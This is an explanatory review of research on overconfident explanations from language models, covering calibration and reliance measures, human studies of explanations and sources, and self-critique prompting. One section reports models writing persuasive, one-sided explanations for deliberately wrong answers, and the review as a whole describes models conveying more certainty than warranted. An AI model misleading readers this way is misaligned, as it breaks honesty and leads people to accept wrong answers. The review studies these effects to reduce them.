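# Reducing overconfidence in AI explanations: self-critique, contrastive explanation and verification prompts

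## What makes an AI explanation overconfident, and how is the harm measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions fluently and readily give reasons for their answers. The reasons tend to read much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Los Angeles or Reno, Nevada, is further west. It answers Los Angeles and, when asked why, says that Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast while Nevada is inland, on the far side of California. Both statements are true, but the conclusion is false because the Californian coast slants so far to the south-east that Reno is more than a degree of longitude west of Los Angeles. The explanation gives someone who didn't already know this a reason to believe the wrong answer.

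An explanation is overconfident when it conveys more certainty than the answer's chance of being right warrants. Researchers have tried to reduce overconfidence by prompting the model to criticise its own answer, argue both for and against it, compare it with an alternative, set out the background knowledge it depends on, or check its claims one at a time. Any of these methods can improve the model's answer or help a person tell right answers from wrong ones, but success at one is no evidence of success at the other. Self-criticism that corrects a wrong answer helps even a reader who believes everything, whereas a list of objections beside an unchanged wrong answer helps only a reader who weighs the objections well.

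### What an explanation explains

The chatbot's defence of Los Angeles is a post-hoc explanation, written to justify an answer the model had already given. A reasoning trace is the long intermediate text that some newer models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generate before they answer. Because this text comes first and looks like working, people tend to take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. Neither is a true account of the computation, which would identify what in the network's arithmetic determined the answer.

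*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier experiments, which it did not repeat, that give reasons to doubt that a trace is such a record. Models do not always follow their own traces, a trace that means nothing to a human reader can still precede a right answer, and correct traces are only loosely associated with correct answers. Most users never see the raw trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead.

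Readers also cannot easily tell a genuine account of a model's reasoning from a post-hoc explanation. Palod and colleagues had participants, 25 per condition, judge R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The post-hoc explanations came from DeepSeek V3, a different model from the one that produced the answers. Participants rated 83% of these explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's actual traces. The size of the gap is uncertain with groups this small, but the result casts doubt on people's ability to recognise a genuine account.

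Here, "explanation" means any text a model gives to justify an answer, whether or not the text describes the computation that produced it. Unfaithfulness and overconfidence are separate faults. A faithful account of a bad guess would not be overconfident if it presented the answer as a guess.

### Whose confidence?

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities give a measure of the model's internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned to the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to add up to one. Short trivia answers have no letters to compare, so the researchers asked a GPT-4o model whether its proposed answer was true or false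 and used the probability it assigned to "true".

A model can also be asked how sure it is, and the number it gives is its stated confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions, report their confidence, and later decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while the token probabilities, once calibrated, stayed much closer to correctness. This result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, described in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), that stated confidence is a direct readout of the token probabilities. None of the four was a reasoning model, so the finding may not carry over to the systems most people now use. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises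 a review by Steyvers and Peters that agrees with the finding. The review concluded that stated confidence is less reliable than confidence recovered from token probabilities, and more likely to be too high.

Most users see neither number and judge from the prose how sure to be. Steyvers and colleagues measured this confidence by showing people a question and the model's explanation, then asking for the probability that the answer was correct. In their illustrative example, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, a reader of the explanation gives it 0.95, and the answer is wrong.

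Readers' confidence depends a good deal on wording. In the same experiments, readers were least confident when explanations opened with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". Hedges also have fairly stable numerical meanings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses hedges chosen with a meta-analysis that placed 35 common expressions on a scale from "impossible" to "definite". The only such expression in the reply about Los Angeles is "must".

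An explanation is overconfident when the confidence it conveys exceeds the answer's real chance of being right. The model's internal probability can't stand in for that real chance, because it can also be too high. Both models that Steyvers and colleagues tested were overconfident even in their token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Confidence is well calibrated if it agrees with the actual rate of being right: of all the answers that someone rates at 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, so that answers rated between 0.8 and 0.9 might share a bin, and compares each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its answers that are right:

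$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, so bins with more answers count for more. Suppose a reader rates 50 answers at 0.9 and another 50 at 0.6, and that 35 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. The first bin is off by 0.2 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.10. If the reader had rated the first group at 0.5, the ECE would also have been 0.10. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a study of overconfidence also has to report the direction of the error.

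A low ECE also doesn't show that a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and a reader assigns 70% confidence to every answer, the reader's ECE is zero, but they have no idea which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measure this ability, called discrimination, using AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

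The models' internal token probabilities scored about 0.75 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on trivia, while people who read the models' default explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were unreliable that was mostly missing from the explanations. Each of these three experiments had only about 40 participants, and the models are several generations old, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

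### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The harm from an overconfident explanation comes from what readers do after reading it, whereas calibration describes only what they believe. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define reliance as the behaviour of following or overriding an AI's recommendations, and trust as a subjective attitude to the system as a whole. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape the decision. For example, people short of time may accept an answer from a system they distrust, and people who trust a system may still overrule it on a subject they know well.

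*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong answer, underreliance as rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance as accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. False trust, a measure from Palod and colleagues, is the number of wrong answers a person accepts divided by all the answers they accept. The overreliance rate, which is easily confused with it, divides the same number by all the wrong answers the person saw.

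*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer et al., 2022) proposes measures that credit people only for decisions in which the advice could have made a difference. People answer before seeing the AI's answer, and only cases where the two answers conflict are used. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's correct answer when their own was wrong. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI's was wrong. The measures exclude cases where someone who was already right agrees with the AI, which seems fair because that agreement reveals little about how the person treats advice.

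Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's makes the task somewhat artificial. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in much real use nobody records a judgment first, and that people who do may cling to it. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* asked for a first answer.

### The reader's accuracy

Three quantities settle how often a reader ends up right. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its right answers that the reader accepts, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the reader accepts. Then

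$$\text{reader's accuracy}=p\cdot r+(1-p)\cdot(1-w)$$

The first term counts right answers accepted, and the second counts wrong answers rejected. Schoeffer and colleagues use the same sum, which they call correct adherence plus correct overriding, but here it is written in terms of rates. It counts rejecting a wrong answer as a success, which is true if the task is to judge the answer or to choose between two options, as when rejecting "Los Angeles" leaves only Reno. In other tasks, rejecting a wrong answer is not enough, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis, for example, still has to find the right one.

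Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. At first, the reader accepts 60 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After a mitigation, such as a warning or a list of objections, the reader accepts 52 right answers and 12 wrong ones. For comparison, the table adds a reader who starts from the same 80 acceptances and withdraws 16 at random, and another who accepts every answer.

| Reader | Right accepted (of 70) | Wrong accepted (of 30) | Overreliance | Underreliance | False trust | Accuracy |
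|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mitigation | 60 | 20 | 67% | 14% | 25% | 70% |
| After the mitigation | 52 | 12 | 40% | 26% | 19% | 70% |
| 16 acceptances withdrawn at random | 48 | 16 | 53% | 31% | 25% | 62% |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The mitigation leaves the reader's accuracy unchanged, even though overreliance falls from 67% to 40% and false trust from 25% to 19%. The reader rejects eight more wrong answers but also eight more right ones. The same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy with a better AI and raised it with a worse one.

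Overreliance can mislead as a headline figure, because the random reader's blind suspicion lowers it from 67% to 53% while also reducing accuracy. Blind suspicion doesn't lower false trust in the same way, but Palod and colleagues note that a person can keep false trust low by judging nearly every answer to be wrong. False trust also depends on how often the AI errs. In their experiment, half the answers were wrong by design, and the false-trust rates of 41% to 47% would have been lower for the same readers with a more accurate model.

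Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether readers accept the right answers. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two interventions on a 70%-accurate AI, each of which raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, the reader accepts only 30 answers in 100, all of them correct. With the second, the reader accepts 90, including all 30 wrong ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to definitions that judge reliance one answer at a time. If a reader cannot check the AI's answers but knows that it is right nine times in ten, the best available policy is to accept them all, yet the usual definition still counts every wrong answer accepted as overreliance. They also point to a contradiction in published results. When a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, that suggests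 too little reliance, yet the usual definition often attributes most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice.

Their alternative takes the cases where the person and the AI disagree and compares the person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. The person's shortfall has two parts, a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and a loss from following it on the wrong occasions. In the table, the reader after the mitigation and the random reader both accept 64 answers, but the reader after the mitigation has a smaller loss of the second kind because they chose better which answers to accept.

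The objection is sound as a point about blame, since a high $w$ does not show that the reader was foolish. But it does show how often readers accepted wrong answers. Together, $r$, $w$ and $p$ are also enough to calculate every percentage in the table, whereas no single column is enough to recover the others. A study of a mitigation should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance, the column that would show whether a mitigation made readers reject more right answers.

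Self-reported trust cannot substitute for either rate, because average trust can rise when $r$ rises, when $w$ rises, when both rise or when neither does. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on interface features that force people to think before they accept an AI's advice, in which participants performed best in the conditions they trusted least.

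## Why do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

People usually hope that AI explanations will let readers notice when the reasons don't make sense and reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), before chatbots came into wide use. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants (84% on the reviews, 65% on the logic questions) recommended an answer and displayed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation. For the reviews, it highlighted the words that favoured the AI's prediction. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had written or condensed from a test-preparation book.

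The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its choice. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, these explanations made participants agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more would have raised their accuracy.

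For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice improved participants' accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the reviews the AI got wrong were easy for people working alone. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been correct, so they may have learned to discount the AI. If so, explanations should do the most harm when readers can't judge the answer themselves, which is often why they ask a chatbot.

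### How much do explanations change what people accept?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in nine. Their confidence in those nine wrong answers averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 5.97 average for the right answers they accepted.

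Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, either their own or examples such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those three cases, ChatGPT had given the right answer on the second attempt. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. A sample of 16 people is too small to establish an effect, and Kim and colleagues used the results only to find features of the responses worth testing. Three features stood out in what participants said and did: explanations, contradictions within or between responses, and sources.

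The experiment that followed had 308 participants, and the researchers preregistered their analysis before collecting any data. Each participant answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI named Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in response to prompts that asked why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct. Kim and colleagues report that it wrote much the same kind of text when they simply asked it the question.

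The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show a reader's accuracy according to the formula, first with Theta, which was actually right 50% of the time, and then with an imaginary AI that is right 90% of the time and whose answers people accept at the same rates.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reader's accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Reader's accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
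|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When the AI gave no sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between questions, an explanation made the odds of accepting a right answer 1.8 times as high. Because the increase was larger for right answers, participants were slightly more accurate overall with explanations than without. This benefit would be larger with a more accurate AI. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 17.2% of the time with an explanation, compared with 21.8% without one.

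Even with no explanation, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible. The acceptance rates may not carry over to subjects that readers know well.

The explanations did little to help participants spot errors. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, participants gave explained right answers 5.52 and explained wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question after seeing the answer alone, but only 28% did after also seeing an explanation.

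### Sources and contradictions

Without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9%, nearly the level for an answer on its own. Sources alone therefore gave the best accuracy with Theta, but sources with an explanation would do better with the hypothetical 90%-accurate AI, because people would have far more right answers to accept.

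Some of the benefit came from what the sources contained. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, participants spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question with sources and 0.89 minutes without them. In the exit questionnaire, 45 people wrote that they had overruled Theta when the sources contradicted it. Most participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

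Links also influenced people just by being there. Some participants said links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they disagreed with Theta's answer because it had none. This did no harm in the experiment, where the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Contradictions gave participants another reason to doubt. During the think-aloud sessions, ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008 and later said 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the right answer. In the experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent,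 which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Consistent explanations therefore raised acceptance of wrong answers by about ten points. The overall average shows a smaller effect because the three self-contradictory explanations lowered it.

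This evidence is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in the explanations for three questions rather than assigning them at random, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject right answers. The contradictions also helped surprisingly little. Participants still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted about seven times in ten, even though the explanations were under 180 words long and needed no special knowledge.

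### Longer explanations and honest wording

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read the models' default explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. Their confidence in those answers was much worse calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Participants' expected calibration error was 0.264 for GPT-3.5's answers and 0.291 for PaLM 2's, compared with 0.104 and 0.154 for the models. Most of the participants' error was overconfidence. On short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, the errors were closer, at 0.165 for participants and 0.141 for the model, though the model tended to be underconfident.

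Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third set gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the answers without reasons. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with answers without reasons, where 0.5 is guessing. But the long versions also contained more reasons, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from length alone.

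The wording of an explanation could instead reflect the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had already collected people's ratings of "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" explanations, whose wording didn't depend on that confidence. To estimate what would happen if it did, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's probability for its answer. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match below 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75.

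| Model | Readers' calibration error: default explanations | Readers' calibration error: matched wording | Readers' AUC: default explanations | Readers' AUC: matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both calibration and discrimination for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gave a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, still better than the default explanations. But no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Over time, people might take such a system's hedges more seriously or stop noticing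 them.

For the "not sure" versions, researchers prompted the model to explain why it was unsure, so readers often saw reasons for doubt as well as a hedge. A further experiment with 81 people came closer to isolating tone by having the multiple-choice models rewrite their default explanations as if they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. In the published example, the unsure version keeps the original argument and adds phrases such as "I believe". The improvements were similar, which suggests that tone alone can produce much of the improvement.

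Matching the wording helped participants judge the model's reliability, but it did not make their own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments. They could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Such a warning is more useful to people who can look up the answer or ask an expert, which these participants could not do.

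The content of an explanation may matter less than its presence if extra text raises confidence without improving judgment. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 assessed forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with a written explanation. In the first of five experiments, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the forecast and the data behind it, and 39.2% when they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5 with the explanation. Neither difference was statistically significant.

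The second experiment included placebic text, which has the form of an explanation but gives no useful information. This also raised the models' confidence, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text mattered more than its content. In their final experiment, explanations appeared to make the models worse at flagging forecasts based on abnormal inputs. The results are a reason for caution about using language models to assess explanations, but they don't show that people react to placebic text in the same way.

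### What happens when a model argues for a wrong answer?

Most of these experiments with people did not instruct the model to be persuasive, but *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) did. The researchers picked a plausible wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and had three models write explanations in its favour. Online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

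GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it only from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. All three increases were statistically significant. But the ratings before the explanations differed by as much as 0.78 between models, more than the largest increase, even though the questions and wrong answers were the same. The workers also agreed poorly with one another. It is plausible that the explanations raised ratings, but the ratings are too noisy to rank the models or estimate precisely how persuasive their explanations were.

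Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to count ten persuasive devices in the explanations. On the common-sense questions, between 79% and 90% of explanations played up the advantages of the wrong answer over the others. Between 67% and 79% selected evidence that favoured it, and a similar share presented only the convenient facts. In a second set of problems, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of explanations subtly changed the question. In one problem, the first sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, "neutral", by arguing that the second sentence leaves out the boys' clothes and the path. That argument addresses whether the second sentence is a complete summary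 of the first, not whether it follows from it.

The instructions explain some of these counts. For the common-sense questions, the prompt told the model to convince the audience that the chosen answer was "definitely correct", to say why each alternative was wrong, and not to admit that any alternative was possible. A model that follows such instructions will sound certain and compare the options one-sidedly. Ajwani and colleagues also didn't count the devices in explanations of right answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the devices are a sign of error. The setup is closest to a person giving a chatbot an answer and asking why it is right, so the results are weaker evidence about how chatbots explain their own answers.

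In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people a table of facts about a person and asked whether that person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student had passed a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by the model. The three kinds of explanation were about equally long, so length can't explain much of any difference between their effects.

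The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make participants less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Explanations did make participants follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with highlighted words. Analyses outside the preregistered plan suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made participants slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues had 40 people for each combination of task and explanation, too few to rule out a modest effect on accuracy.

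### Which causes have researchers tested?

One proposed cause is that readers take fluency as a sign of competence. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to check an explanation rely on superficial features such as fluency. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing polished and clumsy versions of the same argument. The closest evidence from people is that length and tone affect readers' confidence. This shows that readers respond to features that may be unrelated to whether the answer is right, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

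Bansal and colleagues tested one-sided evidence more directly by comparing explanations of only the AI's choice with explanations that also gave the case for its second choice. On the reviews, for example, the two-sided explanations highlighted both positive and negative words. In the pilot study, participants who saw both sides were less inclined to accept the AI's wrong answers. In the main study, however, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation on any of the three tasks.

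The researchers also tried showing counter-evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with those recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve. One reason is that low confidence was a poor guide to which recommendations were wrong. On each set of reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were right, so participants who just became more suspicious would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. The AI's high-confidence mistakes also came with no counter-evidence. One-sided explanations do seem to contribute to overreliance, but adding the other side helps only if readers can weigh the two.

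The third proposed cause is training on human preferences, which developers commonly use for chatbots. People compare alternative responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this training may make models too convincing. Consistent with this hypothesis, participants in a study by Kim and colleagues rated answers with explanations as much better justified than those without, even when the answer was wrong. A model trained on ratings like these would be rewarded for explaining its mistakes persuasively.

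Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a cause that doesn't depend on preference training. Once a language model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it, even if the model's confidence in the answer was low. If so, a model without preference training would still write overconfident explanations. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help separate the two hypotheses, but none of these studies did so.

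## Does a model's answer improve when it is told to criticise it?

If a model tends to write text that supports whatever answer it has already given, an obvious remedy is to tell it to look for faults instead. Self-critique usually takes the form of a loop. For their harder question sets, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used a typical version:

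1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows the model its answer and tells it to look for specific mistakes of fact or logic, without assuming that the answer is right or wrong. If it finds none, it writes "No errors found." It doesn't offer a new answer yet.
3. A third prompt supplies the question, the answer and the critique, and the model writes a final answer. If the critique found no errors, the model should keep its original reasoning.
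4. The loop stops. Stav and colleagues stopped after one revision, but other versions run for several rounds or until the critique finds nothing more to fix.

How much a model can improve its answer by criticising it depends on what information it has. With no new information, the model that placed Los Angeles west of Reno can find the mistake only by using something it learned in training, such as that Reno lies near 120 degrees west and Los Angeles near 118. With a tool such as a map service, it can look up both longitudes. With a reference answer, it is told that Reno is farther west and only has to work out where its argument went wrong. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely have a reference answer, so results obtained with one are weak evidence of how much self-critique would help them.

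### The early dispute

*Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues (2023), reported large gains from having a model criticise and rewrite its own output. In the scores reproduced in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), GPT-4 rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on dialogue replies and from 3.8 to 36.2 on rewriting text with the opposite sentiment. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. Dialogue and rewriting are largely matters of preference. A reply can become more engaging with each draft, and there is no single correct answer that a revision could replace with a wrong one.

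Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested models on reasoning problems, which have correct answers, and found that they often failed to improve without outside feedback. Stav and colleagues, who summarise the dispute, add that some of the gains reported elsewhere depended on giving the self-critique loop the correct answers. If an answer key determines which answers to revise, the model revises only wrong ones, so accuracy can't fall. Without the key, the model must also decide which answers to change, and it sometimes changes right ones.

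### Repairs and damage

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measure the two effects separately. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before revision. The "confidence level", $CL$, is the chance that a right answer survives revision, and the "critique score", $CS$, is the chance that revision repairs a wrong one. Despite its name, $CL$ has nothing to do with how sure the model says it is. Then

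$$\text{accuracy after}=a\cdot CL+(1-a)\cdot CS$$

Suppose $CL$ is 0.95 and $CS$ is 0.15. Out of 100 questions, a model that starts at 80% accuracy keeps 76 of its 80 right answers and repairs 3 of its 20 wrong ones, so it falls to 79%. A model that starts at 60% keeps 57 right answers and repairs 6 wrong ones, so it rises to 63%. At a starting accuracy of 75%, the loop spoils as many answers as it repairs. The same $CL$ and $CS$ can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong one has more right answers to lose.

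Yang and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024, mostly by repeating the question after the first answer. On school maths problems, Llama3-8B kept 92% of its right answers and corrected 45% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71% to 78%. On common-sense questions, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 53% of its wrong answers but kept only 82% of its right ones. Because it had started at 85%, its accuracy fell to 77%.

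They then tried two other follow-up prompts on Llama3-8B. The confidence prompt began "I think your answer is likely to be correct" and asked the model to refine its answer. The critique prompt was "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again." The table averages the results over three tests: school maths, multiple-choice exam questions, and yes/no questions about a passage. Average accuracy before revision was 65.2%. The last column comes from applying the formula to each test.

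| Follow-up prompt | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers repaired (CS) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 69.0% |
| Confidence prompt | 96.2% | 14.6% | 67.2% |
| Critique prompt | 67.8% | 48.7% | 60.2% |

Each prompt improved one rate but worsened the other, and neither did as well as repeating the question. The critique prompt made the model more likely to change its answers, but the changes were not concentrated enough on wrong answers. This is unsurprising, since "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without asking the model to find an error. A prompt that requires the model to name a specific error might do better, but a test on one small model is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

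Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found a similar pattern with 11 open-weight models. Zhang held their first answers to the yes/no questions fixed and compared five ways of asking for a revision, which ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. More forceful instructions to switch made the models change additional answers, more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

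Training can improve both rates at once. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of right answers to keep and wrong answers to correct. On the yes/no questions, revision then raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers alone, revision barely changed its accuracy, from 63.6% to 63.8%.

### When a second look helps

Stav and colleagues suspected that self-critique works best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Their clearest case was SAT, a logic puzzle that sets conditions on a group of true/false variables and asks for values that satisfy them all. Finding the values can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions one by one. They compared SAT with BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of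 expert-level questions.

All five models tested improved on SAT, and revision changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. Results on the other tests were much more mixed. The table shows two of the model families, with the published counts converted into $CL$ and $CS$.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers repaired (CS) | Accuracy after |
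|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 100% | 74% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 62% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 23% | 12% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 97% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 73% | 16% | 35.4% |

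A rise in accuracy isn't always evidence that a model has corrected its mistakes. On HLE, Claude Haiku first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, then got 17 of those wrong and 22 others right. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes, and the net gain of five answers was not statistically significant.

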